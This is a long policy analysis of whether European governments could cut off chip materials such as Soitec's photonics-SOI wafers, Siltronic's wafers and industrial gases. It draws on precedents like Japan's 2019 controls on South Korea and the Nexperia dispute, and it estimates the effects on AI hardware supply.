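The 2018 shares come from *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023), a study for a Japanese economic research institute, and the 2019 shares come from the logistics company DHL. The two figures for polyimide are far apart, probably because the customs category behind the 2018 figure also includes many ordinary plastics. A country can look well supplied in trade statistics and still depend on one source for the grade it needs.

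In 2018 South Korea imported about $510 million of goods in these three categories from Japan. Its chip exports that year came to about $127 billion.

Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's exports of the chemicals to South Korea with its exports of them to other countries and its exports of other products, from January 2017 to May 2021. They estimated that hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 87.9 per cent in value and 97.5 per cent in weight, so the average price per kilogram rose nearly fivefold. Japan was probably still shipping small amounts of the purest grades, which Korean producers could not yet match.

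Photoresist exports did not fall. Importers rushed to buy in July, and the controls covered only the resists for EUV lithography, which Samsung was just starting to use in volume. In August, Japan reportedly approved enough for three months of Samsung's production, then enough for six more (SamMobile, *Samsung secures 6 months' worth of photoresist amid trade restrictions*, 2019). In December, it again let exporters apply for three-year bulk licences for photoresist, but not for the other two chemicals, according to Shilov's *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* (2019). Japan never withheld photoresist, the chemical South Korea could least replace, for long, so the episode is a poor guide to how long Samsung could have lasted without EUV photoresist.

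The 2019 restrictions also came when memory demand was weak, so a delay would have cost chipmakers less than it would in 2026. Makioka and Zhang found no noticeable change in South Korea's chip exports.

The study did find large changes in South Korea's trade in chipmaking machines. Imports from the Netherlands fell by 54.7 per cent and exports to China rose by 506.2 per cent, which the study interprets as a sign that Korean companies may have moved some production to China to secure their chemicals. This evidence is weaker because a few machines that cost over $100 million each can dominate the figures, and by 2021 imports from the Netherlands were back at about their 2017 level.

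### Photoresist from Belgium

One way around the controls was through a Japanese company's factory in Europe. JSR, one of the three Japanese makers of the best photoresists, had set up a joint venture with the Belgian research centre imec to make EUV photoresist. In *EUV Resist Manufacturing Facility completed* (2017), two years before the dispute, JSR announced that the plant was ready.

Makioka and Zhang estimate that South Korea's imports from Belgium in the photoresist and polyimide categories rose by 445 per cent after the controls. They cite a report in the Japanese business daily Nikkei that Samsung had begun buying from the joint venture. A professor in Seoul told the newspaper that Samsung had secured six to ten months' supply.

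The customs data fit this account. In 2018 South Korea paid about $5.50 a kilogram for Belgian photoresist and $150 for Japanese photoresist, so the Belgian product was very unlikely to be for leading-edge chips. The Belgian price began to rise just after the controls. Imports from Belgium were still modest, since a 445 per cent rise on the 2018 figure would be about $32 million a year, compared with nearly $400 million from Japan. But EUV needed only a little resist at the time.

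Japan's licences applied only to goods leaving Japan, so the photoresist shipped from Belgium did not need one. Soitec could similarly keep supplying customers from its Singapore plant if a French order covered only its Bernin site.

### What South Korea built

The threat did not stop any fab, but in August 2019 the South Korean government responded by promising 7.8 trillion won, about $6.4 billion, over seven years for domestic materials, parts and equipment. The total was more than twelve times what the country paid Japan each year for the three chemicals.

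Korean companies made progress on hydrogen fluoride first. Soulbrain, which already supplied chipmakers, was finishing a new plant for high-purity hydrogen fluoride. An executive told the Taipei Times (2019) that the government had sped up the paperwork and that construction should end in September, less than three months after the controls began. The Korean technology newspaper ETNews later reported that Soulbrain had doubled its planned output of liquid hydrogen fluoride and that SK Materials had succeeded in making the gas form.

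By a rough calculation, an 87.9 per cent fall from Japan's 2018 sales of $73 million would have left a gap of about $64 million. Makioka and Zhang's estimates imply that imports from Taiwan, China and the United States rose by a total of about $25 million. Korean factories probably supplied most of the rest, though chipmakers may also have run down their stocks.

Some of the new supply created a new dependence on China, which dominates supply of the crude chemical that refiners in Japan and South Korea purify. ETNews warned that a country that controls the raw material could be a bigger threat to South Korea than Japan, which imports it.

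Korean industry easily replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride, but not photoresist or fluorinated polyimide. *Two Years After Japan's Trade War, South Korea's Material Industry is Thriving*, a piece in the newsletter Blue Roof Politics, argued that Korean industry had easily replaced the Japanese imports in general, but ETNews found that imports of both photoresist and fluorinated polyimide from Japan rose in 2020. Dongjin Semichem, a Korean company, was already selling Samsung resists for coarser patterns in 2019, but Korean newspapers did not report Samsung using its EUV resist until the end of 2022, and then for only one layer. According to DIGITIMES, South Korea still relied heavily on Japanese photoresist when JSR announced a new Korean factory in 2024, although import volumes had been falling for some years.

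That factory, at Cheongju, will make a newer, tin-based EUV photoresist for Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *JSR builds first Taiwan photoresist plant*. Makioka and Zhang had earlier found that Japanese companies raised their production inside South Korea after 2019. So South Korea still depends on Japanese companies, but Tokyo can stop less of the supply at its border. Export restrictions give companies good reason to move production closer to their customers, and Soitec, Merck and Air Liquide would have the same reason if European governments restricted their exports.

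The controls do not appear to have changed South Korea's conduct. The court rulings stood, and the controls lasted more than three and a half years. Japan lifted them in March 2023, soon after a new South Korean president proposed that a Korean foundation pay the wartime labourers.

### Gas plants in Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the three largest Western gas companies gave up their plants in Russia. As far as public reports show, the plants kept running without them.

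Air Liquide had about 720 staff and 18 plants in Russia, according to the business database Leave Russia. At Cherepovets it supplied the steelmaker Severstal through a joint venture with capacity for more than 7,000 tonnes of oxygen a day (Air Liquide, 2019). In September 2022 the company announced it would sell the business to its local managers, partly to keep supplying oxygen to hospitals (Air Liquide, 2022).

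The sale was still unfinished three years later. On 29 August 2025 President Putin signed a decree that placed Air Liquide's Russian companies under state administration. Air Liquide (2025) said it would examine its options. Sukharev and Soshnikov (2025), reporters for the Russian-language investigative project Systema, found that the new administrator was a firm with no employees. Its owner had been Air Liquide's director of relations with the Russian authorities until 2024.

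Air Products transferred its Russian company to a firm part-owned by one of its managers in August 2022 and took the shares as collateral, according to Interfax's *U.S. industrial gas producer Air Products exits Russian business* (2022). In May 2025 a director of Cryogenmash, a Russian builder of air separation plants, said the country's industrial gas market had shrunk only slightly in 2024. He had a reason to sound optimistic because his company sells these plants, but a widespread loss of oxygen would have been hard to hide.

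The companies that left Russia lost money. Air Liquide wrote off €586 million, more than twice its 2021 sales in Russia. Linde concluded in June 2022 that it no longer controlled its Russian subsidiaries. It recorded a charge of $993 million (Interfax's *Linde deconsolidates Russian assets, records losses of $1 bln*, 2022) and received nothing in return.

Linde's engineering business lost more. In 2021 it agreed to help build a gas complex at Ust-Luga on the Baltic for RusChemAlliance, a company half-owned by Gazprom, but it stopped work in 2022 because of EU sanctions. A St Petersburg court then froze nearly $500 million of Linde's assets, including its rights in several gas plants (Insurance Journal, 2024). *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to Linde's 2025 accounts, reports that RusChemAlliance enforced a judgment against Linde's shares in two Russian joint ventures in late 2024.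 Linde's partners bought the shares and RusChemAlliance kept the money, although a Hong Kong court had ordered it to drop the case. At the end of 2025 Linde still had $1.9 billion of liabilities from its Russian disputes.

This is the closest thing to a test of whether on-site gas plants give suppliers leverage, but an imperfect one. Neither Air Liquide nor Linde tried to switch its plants off. Steelworks can use oxygen that is about 99.5 per cent pure, so a crew able to supply them might still produce gas impure enough to ruin a fab's wafers. Russia also had its own maker of such plants.

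Other governments could take a plant from its owner as easily as Russia did. Local staff there knew how to run the equipment, and a decree changed who gave them orders. Taiwan, South Korea or the United States would move much faster than Russia did, because a fab can go only days without nitrogen.

Linde's withdrawal had more effect on plants that hadn't been built yet. Gazprom had planned to start the Ust-Luga complex in 2023 but was still building it in 2025. Air Liquide could delay SK Hynix's packaging plant in Indiana in the same way.

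Russia also retaliated against the assets within its reach, whether or not they were related to the dispute. Air Liquide's electronics customers bring in more than ten times what its Russian business did, and most of the plants that serve them are in Asia. A French order to cut off a Taiwanese fab would put those plants at risk.

### China's helium ban

On 10 July 2026 China banned helium exports with immediate effect and no stated end date (Xinhua's *China imposes temporary export ban on helium*, 2026). A commerce ministry spokesman said the ban was meant to protect domestic supply. China imports more than 85 per cent of its helium (Nurmamat's *Helium squeeze*, 2026), so the ban mostly stopped re-exports of foreign helium. If China uses about 25 million cubic metres a year, its own output is under 4 million, or 2 per cent of the world's.

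China banned helium exports to shield its chipmakers and hospitals from the loss of Qatari helium and from Russia's export controls, according to China Economic Review's *China bans helium exports amid global shortage* (2026). Beijing was not trying to put pressure on anyone. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, took the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the Middle East risks to ease quickly.

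The ban barely affected Asian chipmakers, because they had already moved to American helium. It matters more as an example of why governments restrict supplies. A European government is more likely to restrict helium to protect its own hospitals' supply during a shortage than to slow AI, and that would encourage other governments to restrict it too.

### Nexperia and the price of retaliation

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, many of which cost a few cents. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy ministry took powers over Nexperia's management decisions, and within days an Amsterdam court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive.

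China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but packages about 70 per cent of the resulting chips at Dongguan in southern China, so the ban cut off European customers from chips whose wafers were made in Hamburg. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada.

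The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, less than seven weeks after China's ban. By then Beijing had begun to exempt chips for civilian use, following a trade truce with Washington, so the ban may not fully explain the suspension. Even so, this is the clearest success of a deliberate cut-off among these cases. It worked because the chips were already approved parts in cars, the carmakers held little stock and China controlled the site where the work was done.

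The court's ruling stayed in force, and both sides kept trying to work around each other. Nexperia's Dutch head office stopped supplying Dongguan with wafers that already had chips made on them. *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, linked this to a 94 per cent fall in Wingtech's revenue in the first half of 2026. That figure overstates the effect of the missing wafers, because Wingtech had also lost control of Nexperia's foreign business and sold its phone-assembly business.

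Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others. It claims they set up a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). In September a court in Dongguan froze 2.1 billion yuan ($300 million) of Nexperia's assets (Yicai Global, *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle*, 2026). The Amsterdam court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech in November, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said the ruling had no legal effect in China.

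A European materials company with a plant in the target country would be exposed in the same way. Soitec sells SOI wafers that Simgui makes in Shanghai, for example, and Merck KGaA has factories in China, Taiwan and South Korea.

### Chinese and American replacements

China and the United States are both paying for plants that could replace European supplies. Most of these programmes started without Europe cutting off any supplies. China is responding mainly to American export controls, and the United States is responding mainly to its reliance on Asia.

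| Product | Who is building | Scale | Quality so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mm wafers | Eswin, in Xi'an | 710,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, about 7% of world capacity, with a target of 1.2 million in 2026 | Mostly for memory and older logic chips, with many sold as test wafers |
| 300 mm SOI wafers | National Silicon Industry Group, in Shanghai | Some tens of thousands a year in 2024 | A pilot line |
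| Specialty gases | PERIC, Huate and others | Foreign companies still had over 80% of China's market around 2020, by Chinese brokers' estimates | Huate says the lithography company ASML has approved its laser gas mixtures |
| 300 mm SOI wafers | GlobalWafers, in Missouri | Up to $406 million of US funding, shared with a plant in Texas | No public figures for photonics wafers |
| Chip-grade polysilicon | Hemlock, in Michigan | Up to $325 million of US funding | Already an approved supplier to wafer makers |

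Eswin's plants alone could supply seven fabs of 100,000 wafers a month, based on the capacity figures in the prospectus for its 2025 stock market listing. But Eswin lost over 700 million yuan in 2024, and National Silicon Industry Group lost nearly a billion. A private company would probably have invested more slowly after such losses, but Chinese state funds and local governments have kept investing, which also helps explain why Siltronic can't raise its prices.

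For now, Eswin's wafers mostly weaken any leverage Europe has over Chinese fabs. The leading fabs outside China, which make most AI accelerators, would have to approve the wafers before using them, and American pressure on chipmakers to avoid Chinese suppliers makes approval less likely.

In SOI, China has concentrated on the low-power FD-SOI type. *Physical AI opens a new growth window for FD-SOI* (Li, 2026) described a Chinese supply chain that includes wafers, fabs and chip design, and the investment arm of the flash-memory maker YMTC is also moving into the field. FD-SOI is not used in optical links, but its top layer is much thinner than that of photonics-SOI, and a company that can make that layer evenly on 300 mm wafers has solved much of the problem of making photonics-SOI.

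The Missouri plant is closer to Western customers. In 2021, GlobalWafers agreed to make 300 mm SOI wafers there for GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker that uses SOI for phone radios and also makes optical chips. The obstacle is partly legal, because Soitec has ended GlobalWafers' Smart Cut licence. A French export ban would give the US government a strong reason to back GlobalWafers in that dispute.

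### When the dependence lasts

Rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, are the best evidence that a supplier can use a cut-off more than once, though people often cite them to show that buyers find someone else after the first. In 2010 China held back shipments to Japan during a dispute over islands. Japan invested in the Australian miner Lynas and reduced its reliance on Chinese supplies from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. But China kept nearly all the refining of the heavier rare earths. When it required export licences for several of them in April 2025, Ford had to stop a plant in Chicago for a week, and later that year Beijing used the controls to bargain with Washington.

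Buyers didn't finish replacing Chinese rare earths after 2010 because Chinese exports resumed and prices collapsed. Mines and refineries outside China then struggled to make money, and few customers would pay extra for a secure supply. South Korea did better with hydrogen fluoride because the government kept funding the effort and chipmakers agreed to buy Korean. So cutting off supply tends to create competitors if someone keeps supporting them after supply resumes.

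Photonics-SOI customers look more like South Korea than like the magnet buyers. They are few and rich, so they could afford to keep a second supplier going at a higher price. Soitec's current contracts make that harder, because customers who have promised to buy from Soitec until 2028 have less left to buy from a rival. But if a French ban stopped Soitec from delivering, those customers would be free to move their orders to Shin-Etsu Handotai.

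### Copying a molecule and copying a wafer

Soulbrain's hydrogen fluoride is the same molecule as Japan's, so a fab that switches to it can keep much the same etching recipe. But a chipmaker that switches to a new maker's photonics-SOI wafers may have to adjust its etching, and even the design of some parts, to get its optical chips working as well as they did before.

How long a replacement takes also depends on how much the new supplier has to develop or expand. Soulbrain was quick partly because it already sold a similar product to the same customers and only had to improve it and make more. Dongjin also sold photoresist to Samsung, but it needed over three years to invent a new formula for a new kind of light. Shin-Etsu Handotai is somewhere between the two with photonics-SOI, because it knows the process but would have to expand enormously. A delay of one to three years seems a reasonable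 guess, compared with a few months for a gas or a simple acid.

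## Who could order a European supplier to stop

Within a few months, France could probably stop Soitec from exporting the photonics-SOI wafers it makes at Bernin. The Netherlands has already used the same legal power on ASML's lithography machines. But French export controls wouldn't stop Soitec's plant in Singapore from delivering. Every European government faces this limit because export controls apply to goods leaving Europe. Most of the gases and many of the chemicals that European companies sell to advanced fabs are made in Asia and the United States.

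### Seats, owners and plants

| Company | Legal seat and main owners | Main plants for advanced chipmakers | What a European government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soitec | Bernin, France; French public investors hold a large block | Bernin, Singapore | France: wafers leaving Bernin |
| Siltronic | Munich; Wacker has just under 15% | Freiberg, Burghausen, Singapore | Germany: wafers from Freiberg and Burghausen |
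| Wacker | Munich; the founding family has a majority | Burghausen, Nünchritz, Charleston (Tennessee) | Germany: polysilicon from its two German plants |
| Merck KGaA | Darmstadt; the founding family has a majority | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, Germany | Germany: materials made in Germany |
| Air Liquide | Paris; no controlling shareholder | Beside fabs in Asia and the United States | France: materials and equipment made in France |
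| Linde | Dublin; mostly investment funds | Beside fabs in Asia and the United States | Germany: equipment for new gas plants; Ireland: almost nothing |

Linde has had its legal seat in Dublin since the merger that created it in 2018. Its shares now trade only in New York, and the Americas accounted for more than two-fifths of its sales in 2024. Ireland could restrict what Linde exports from Ireland, but that would affect hardly any chipmakers. Germany has slightly more influence because Linde's engineering division, near Munich, designs air separation plants and makes some of their parts. A German ban on exporting those parts could delay a new plant, but it wouldn't interrupt the nitrogen supply in Phoenix.

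Merck KGaA's largest site for semiconductor materials is at Kaohsiung in Taiwan. The company spent €500 million on it, opened it in December 2025 and planned to start production there in 2026, mainly of thin-film materials, specialty gases and chemical mixtures. Merck also makes materials in South Korea and, largely through its purchase of Versum, in the United States. Its worldwide expansion cost more than €3 billion over five years, and the company says the aim was to make supply chains more resilient. Because of the expansion, Germany can stop fewer of the deliveries that Taiwanese fabs depend on.

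Soitec is the only one of these companies in which a European state has a large stake. In 2016, when Soitec needed capital, three investors each took 14.5 per cent: the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the investment arm of France's atomic energy commission (CEA), and China's National Silicon Industry Group. The Chinese group has since sold most of its stake, which fell to 4.59 per cent of the shares and 7.25 per cent of the votes on 30 April 2026, according to *Déclaration de franchissement de seuil* (2026), a notice from the French markets regulator, the AMF. Its share of the votes is higher because French companies often give two votes to shares held for at least two years.

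The French state has been selling Soitec shares too. Caisse des dépôts, a public financial group, held 12.16 per cent of the company's shares and 17.84 per cent of the votes in June, nearly all through Bpifrance (AMF's *Déclaration de franchissement de seuils* (2026)). CEA's investment arm also has a seat on the board, according to Soitec's announcement of a new representative.

These holdings don't let the state order Soitec to stop selling. Under French law, directors must act in the company's interest, and a board that cut off its best customers to please one shareholder would risk lawsuits. The holdings are more useful for influencing slower decisions, such as how much production Soitec moves to Singapore. The Chinese group has even less influence through its shares, which matter less to it than its licence to make SOI wafers.

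### The takeover that Germany let lapse

In December 2020 the Taiwanese wafer maker GlobalWafers offered €125 a share for Siltronic, and Wacker promised to sell it a stake of about 30.8 per cent (Wacker, 2020). GlobalWafers then raised its offer to €145 a share, or €4.35 billion in total. By March 2021, holders of 70.27 per cent of the shares had accepted, and the Taipei Times reported that the purchase would create the world's second-largest wafer maker.

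The purchase also needed approval from competition authorities and from the German economics ministry, which can block foreign purchases of companies in sensitive fields. China's competition authority approved it only in January 2022, ten days before the offer expired. The German ministry said it could not finish its review in time, and the bid lapsed. GlobalWafers had offered far-reaching commitments to ease German concerns and called the outcome a "non-decision", according to the electronics news site Evertiq.

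After the Taiwanese bid for Siltronic failed, the company went on selling as before, and its wafers needed no new licences. The failure added little to Germany's ability to withhold wafers, because German export law would also have applied to the plants in Freiberg and Burghausen under a Taiwanese owner.

Germany kept a head office in Munich that decides where to build, what to develop and which lines to close when demand is weak. A foreign owner might have moved more of this work to Asia, although Siltronic's German managers put its newest plant in Singapore. After its bid failed, GlobalWafers said it would consider the effect on its investment strategy. A few months later, it chose Texas for a new 300 mm wafer plant, which it might have done anyway.

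Another bidder might find Siltronic easier to buy now. Wacker sold 2.1 million shares in May, which cut its stake to about 24 per cent (Wacker, 2026). In June, Siltronic issued new shares equal to 10 per cent of its capital (trend.at, *Wafer-Hersteller Siltronic besorgt sich frisches Kapital*, 2026). In September, Wacker put another 2.2 million shares up for sale, which would leave it with just under 15 per cent (trend.at, *Wacker Chemie reduziert Siltronic-Anteil weiter*, 2026).

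The other two large shareholders, the investment company HAL Trust and GlobalWafers' parent, now have about 13.7 per cent and 12.4 per cent, assuming they kept what they held at the end of 2025 and bought no new shares. Nobody holds the 25 per cent normally needed to block major changes at a German company.

GlobalWafers may also give up its stake. It used its 4.1 million Siltronic shares to back €345 million of securities that investors can exchange for them, according to Nomura's *How a Unique Financing Reduced Costs for Taiwan's GlobalWafers*. That is about €84 a share, close to the price just before Wacker's September sale. None of these changes affects Germany's power over exports, and the government could still review any foreign purchase of a large stake.

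### What the EU's control list covers

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, requires a licence to export goods on a common list of products with both civilian and military uses. National authorities decide on the licences, so Soitec would apply to the French government and Siltronic to the German one.

| Material | On the EU list? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary silicon wafers, polished or epitaxial | No |
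| Photonics-SOI wafers | No |
| Wafers with several layers of different crystals grown on top of one another | Yes, for certain materials |
| Silicon carbide and gallium nitride wafers with very high electrical resistance | Yes |
| Photoresists for EUV lithography | Yes |
| Very pure arsine and phosphine, gases used to add dopants | Yes, unless heavily diluted |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Yes, because it can be used to make nerve agents |
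| Nitrogen, neon and ordinary helium | No |

Two entries come close to covering photonics-SOI. One covers crystal layers grown by epitaxy, but Soitec bonds its silicon to glass instead. The other includes thin crystal layers bonded to a base, but only if the base is made of many small crystals and has very high resistance, and the base of a photonics-SOI wafer is a single crystal. The American list has matching entries because both lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among about forty countries. Photonics-SOI therefore appears to be on no Western control list today.

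Under the regulation, the European Commission can add it to the list only to match commitments that member states have made through international arrangements of this kind. In 2025 the Commission added several types of chipmaking equipment and some materials for epitaxy this way. Authorities can also demand a licence for unlisted goods, but mainly when the goods might be used for weapons of mass destruction or by a military user in a country under an arms embargo, and sales to a Taiwanese fab meet neither condition.

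### National controls in France and Germany

A single member state can act faster. Article 9 of the regulation allows it to ban exports of unlisted goods, or require licences for them, on grounds of public security or human rights. The Dutch government announced controls on some ASML machines in March 2023, published the rules at the end of June and applied them from September. In 2024, France introduced national controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, which took effect a month after the order. Germany added similar items that July. French ministers could add photonics-SOI in the same way and then refuse licences or leave applications unanswered.

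Germany's foreign trade law also lets the economics ministry act more quickly, with a direct order prohibiting a particular transaction, without first listing the product. The order lapses after six months unless the government turns it into a regulation. That is long enough to hold back a shipment of polysilicon, but wafer makers could plan around a known end date.

The main legal difficulty would be justifying a ban. In 1995 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Germany's refusal to let the company Werner export an industrial furnace to Libya, and accepted that public security covers serious threats to foreign relations or to peace between nations. A French ban aimed at one country's military use of AI would therefore be fairly easy to defend. A ban meant to slow AI everywhere would be new, and France would have to show that the technology itself threatens public security and that withholding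 wafers is a proportionate response. France could argue this, particularly if its own experts had warned of the danger. Soitec or a customer could still ask a French court to suspend the order while it considered the case.

A French export ban would also not cover sales within the EU's single market. STMicroelectronics, which makes optical chips at Crolles in France for use in data centres, could keep buying Soitec's wafers and exporting the finished chips unless France listed the chips too. A trader in another EU country could re-export the wafers unless that country's authorities intervened.

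Europe has been most willing to restrict exports when it was itself short of the goods. In January 2021, within days of a dispute over late deliveries, the Commission introduced export licensing for Covid vaccines under separate rules on shortages of essential goods. Italy used it that March to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. If optical parts ran short in Europe, the same rules could justify keeping wafers in Europe, but they could not justify restricting exports to slow data centres elsewhere.

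### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023, lets the EU restrict exports of any goods, whether or not they are on an export control list. The EU may use it only when another country applies or threatens trade or investment measures to force a policy choice on the EU or one of its members. The EU could therefore use it if Washington threatened tariffs to make the EU drop its AI rules, but not simply to slow AI chip production.

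The Commission first examines the case, normally for up to four months. If it finds coercion, it asks ministers from the member states, voting in the Council, to confirm the finding within eight weeks, or ten at most. The Commission then tries to negotiate, and it normally has up to six months to decide whether countermeasures are justified. A committee of member states votes on the measures before they take effect. The procedure could take about a year, although the Commission can move faster in an urgent case.

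Both votes require a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. No country has a veto, but four countries with more than 35 per cent of the population can block a decision. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria together would be enough. Germany would probably hesitate, since its carmakers and machine builders would expect to be the first targets of American retaliation.

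A ban on exports to the United States would stop deliveries to American fabs, but Tower could still buy Soitec's wafers for its fabs in Israel and sell the optical chips it makes from them to American customers. To prevent that, the EU would have to make Soitec's customers outside the United States promise not to supply the country, and check that they kept the promise. The EU's ordinary sanctions can also cover any product, but all 27 governments have to agree to them.

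### What host countries could do in return

A government that hosts a foreign-owned plant can order it to deliver even if the parent company's government forbids it. France has been the host country in two such disputes. In 1965 the US Treasury told the American company Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers that the buyer planned to export to China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court. The court appointed a temporary administrator to run the business, and the contract went ahead.

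In 1982 the Reagan administration barred the foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The French government ordered the American-owned Dresser-France to ship its compressors. The US government cut the subsidiary off from American goods and technology in response, but lifted the pipeline sanctions that November.

Host governments can also take control of a plant within days. When Gazprom abruptly gave up its German subsidiary in spring 2022, the German economics ministry used a six-month order of the kind described above to put the business under the country's network regulator by the following Monday. Russia later took control of Air Liquide's plants in much the same way.

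The US Defense Production Act lets the president make companies fill priority orders before others, as long as Congress keeps renewing it. If the president used it to protect TSMC's nitrogen supply, Linde's staff in Phoenix would break American law by obeying a head office instruction to shut it off. South Korea has similar powers. When a Chinese export restriction left the country short of urea in 2021, the government ordered importers and producers to report their stocks and limited how they could sell urea.

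Washington also has rules that apply to some goods made outside the United States with American technology, software or equipment. It used them in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. The rules can only block sales, so Washington couldn't use them to make Soitec ship wafers. Denying Soitec American machines and spare parts would only reduce its output further. The rules would be a stronger threat against European buyers, because TSMC makes AI accelerators with American equipment and the United States could stop it from selling them to Europe.

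If Washington wanted to replace a supplier, American law would let the government and its contractors use the supplier's patented inventions without permission, and the patent owner could sue for compensation. A host country could also exclude the company from future projects or subsidies, a serious threat to Air Liquide and Linde. China could go further and stop exports from a European company's Chinese plants, as it did with Nexperia.

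### A plant in Europe and a European-owned plant abroad

European governments have avoided claiming the power to command foreign subsidiaries. Since 1996 the EU has had a law to shield its companies from certain American sanctions that apply outside the United States. In its own sanctions against Russia, the EU has since June 2024 required parent companies only to make their "best efforts" to keep foreign subsidiaries from undermining the measures. France could ask Soitec's managers to stop production in Singapore, but European law has never clearly required companies to do that.

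France could still interfere with the Singapore plant indirectly by adding the technology for making photonics-SOI to its national list, which would stop engineers at Bernin from sending new recipes or helping to fix faults. The plant already has a process that some customers have approved, so it could probably keep making the same wafers for a while. The ban would affect new products and extra production lines first. Singapore's government would decide on exports from the plant, and it would have little reason to enforce a French ban because the country depends on its chip industry.

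Germany has even less control over Siltronic's operations in Singapore. Samsung helped found the company that runs Siltronic's first 300 mm plant there and kept a minority stake after Siltronic took control in 2014. If Siltronic's headquarters in Munich ordered the plant to stop, Samsung, one of its biggest customers, could challenge the order as a shareholder.

No foreign government could put an administrator into a European plant such as Soitec's in Bernin, or order its staff to ship goods. Other countries would have to rely on economic pressure, which takes longer and also hurts the country that applies it. The US government couldn't take over a Soitec photonics-SOI plant at home either, because Soitec has none there. Its chief executive, Laurent Rémont, told Vifflin that he saw no need for an American plant "at this stage".

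France's control over Soitec's wafers will last longer if the company's production in Singapore grows slowly. According to a correction to Vifflin's report, Rémont's estimate of six to twelve months for the empty building there refers to when Soitec would decide whether to equip it, not when it could add output. In the meantime, French control shrinks mainly as more customers approve wafers from the existing Singapore plant.

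## What a European cut-off would do to AI hardware

If France banned exports of photonics-SOI wafers, AI data centres could lose anything from nothing to about a year's supply of optical links, depending mainly on how much Soitec's Singapore plant kept shipping. A German export ban on ordinary wafers would probably not affect AI hardware, because makers of phones and cars would go short first. These are rough estimates, since companies don't disclose how much stock they hold or which suppliers they have approved.

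### Who goes short first

AI companies can usually outbid other buyers. Mayuki Hashimoto, chairman of the Japanese wafer maker Sumco, told investors in November 2025 that AI chips sold for ten times the price of conventional ones, according to the transcript in Alpha Spread's *Sumco Corp*. I therefore assume that AI buyers get first pick of whatever approved suppliers can still deliver. Let *r* be the share of normal supply that remains after a cut-off and *a* the share that AI normally uses. If *r* is at least as large as *a*, AI production gets all the supply it needs. Otherwise it gets only *r*/*a* of what it needs, and the shortage lasts from when stocks run out until replacement supply arrives.

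### Ordinary wafers

Hashimoto estimated that HBM takes 200,000 to 250,000 wafers of 300 mm a month, and that logic chips of the 5-nanometre generation and newer, which include AI accelerators, take about 500,000. Working back from Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026) gives world shipments of roughly 3,310 million square inches, across all wafer sizes, in the third quarter of 2025. If 300 mm wafers made up three-quarters of that area, fabs received about 7.5 million of them a month, and HBM and the newest logic chips took about a tenth.

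That tenth includes processors for phones and PCs, but it leaves out the ordinary memory, storage and power chips in AI servers. Siltronic's *Investor Presentation* (2026) gives a wider measure, estimating that servers of every kind used 18 per cent of wafer area in 2025. The company also estimates that their use will grow by 44 per cent in 2026 while total demand grows by 7 per cent, which would raise their share to about 24 per cent.

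Siltronic has at most 13 per cent of the market. If all its plants stopped, the remaining 87 per cent would still be more than three times what the world's servers need. Germany could stop only the wafers made in Germany. If those were half of Siltronic's output, AI would lose nothing and all other users together would get about 9 per cent less.

Many of those users are carmakers and machine builders, some of them German. They would have some protection at first. Hashimoto said customers had bought more wafers than they needed to honour their contracts, and had rented warehouses to store them. Most of the surplus wafers were for older logic chips, which go into cars and household goods.

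Rivals have less room to help than they did a year ago. *GlobalWafers says AI demand is lifting utilization* (Chen, 2026) reported that the Taiwanese company's factories were very busy. Sumco expected to run at full capacity in the last quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). SK Siltron was about to open a new plant in South Korea in July (Wang, 2026, *SK Siltron to bring new 300mm wafer capacity online*), but few others are likely to follow soon. UBS estimates that 300 mm prices would have to rise by about 35 per cent by 2028 for new capacity to earn its cost of capital, according to *SILTRONIC profitiert vom drohenden Wafer-Engpass* (2026).

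AI would have less slack in the most advanced wafers, because wafers made for older chips can't replace them. AI may use three-quarters of them, or more. In its presentation, Siltronic claims a "leading position" in power wafers but calls itself only a "supplier" of leading-edge ones, so its share of those is probably modest. If it supplied a fifth, all from Germany, the remaining 80 per cent would still cover AI's three-quarters. If AI used 90 per cent, AI chip output would fall by 11 per cent until rival wafer makers converted older lines. Sumco has already chosen to convert older lines and has put off two new plants, according to TrendForce's *SUMCO Delays Construction of Two Silicon Wafer Fabs Amid Market Shift* (2026).

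Polysilicon gives Germany much more leverage, but over cars and phones rather than AI. If a German ban removed 45 per cent of the world's chip-grade polysilicon, the rest would still be enough to supply all servers twice over. If servers were supplied in full, all other users would have to cut their use by 59 per cent once stocks ran out. That would shut down much of the world's car and phone production, including at Germany's own carmakers, while AI chip production continued.

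### Photonics-SOI

AI data centres probably use most photonics-SOI wafers, so there are few other buyers to outbid. The estimates below assume that AI takes four-fifths and that Soitec makes 95 per cent of the total. Some AI links could also switch to copper or to other kinds of optical module. If *q* is the share that could switch, the shortfall is

*d* = 1 − *r*/*a* − *q*

If replacement takes *T* months and customers hold stocks worth *S* months of normal use, the total loss, measured in months of AI's normal supply, is

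loss = *d* × *T* − *S*

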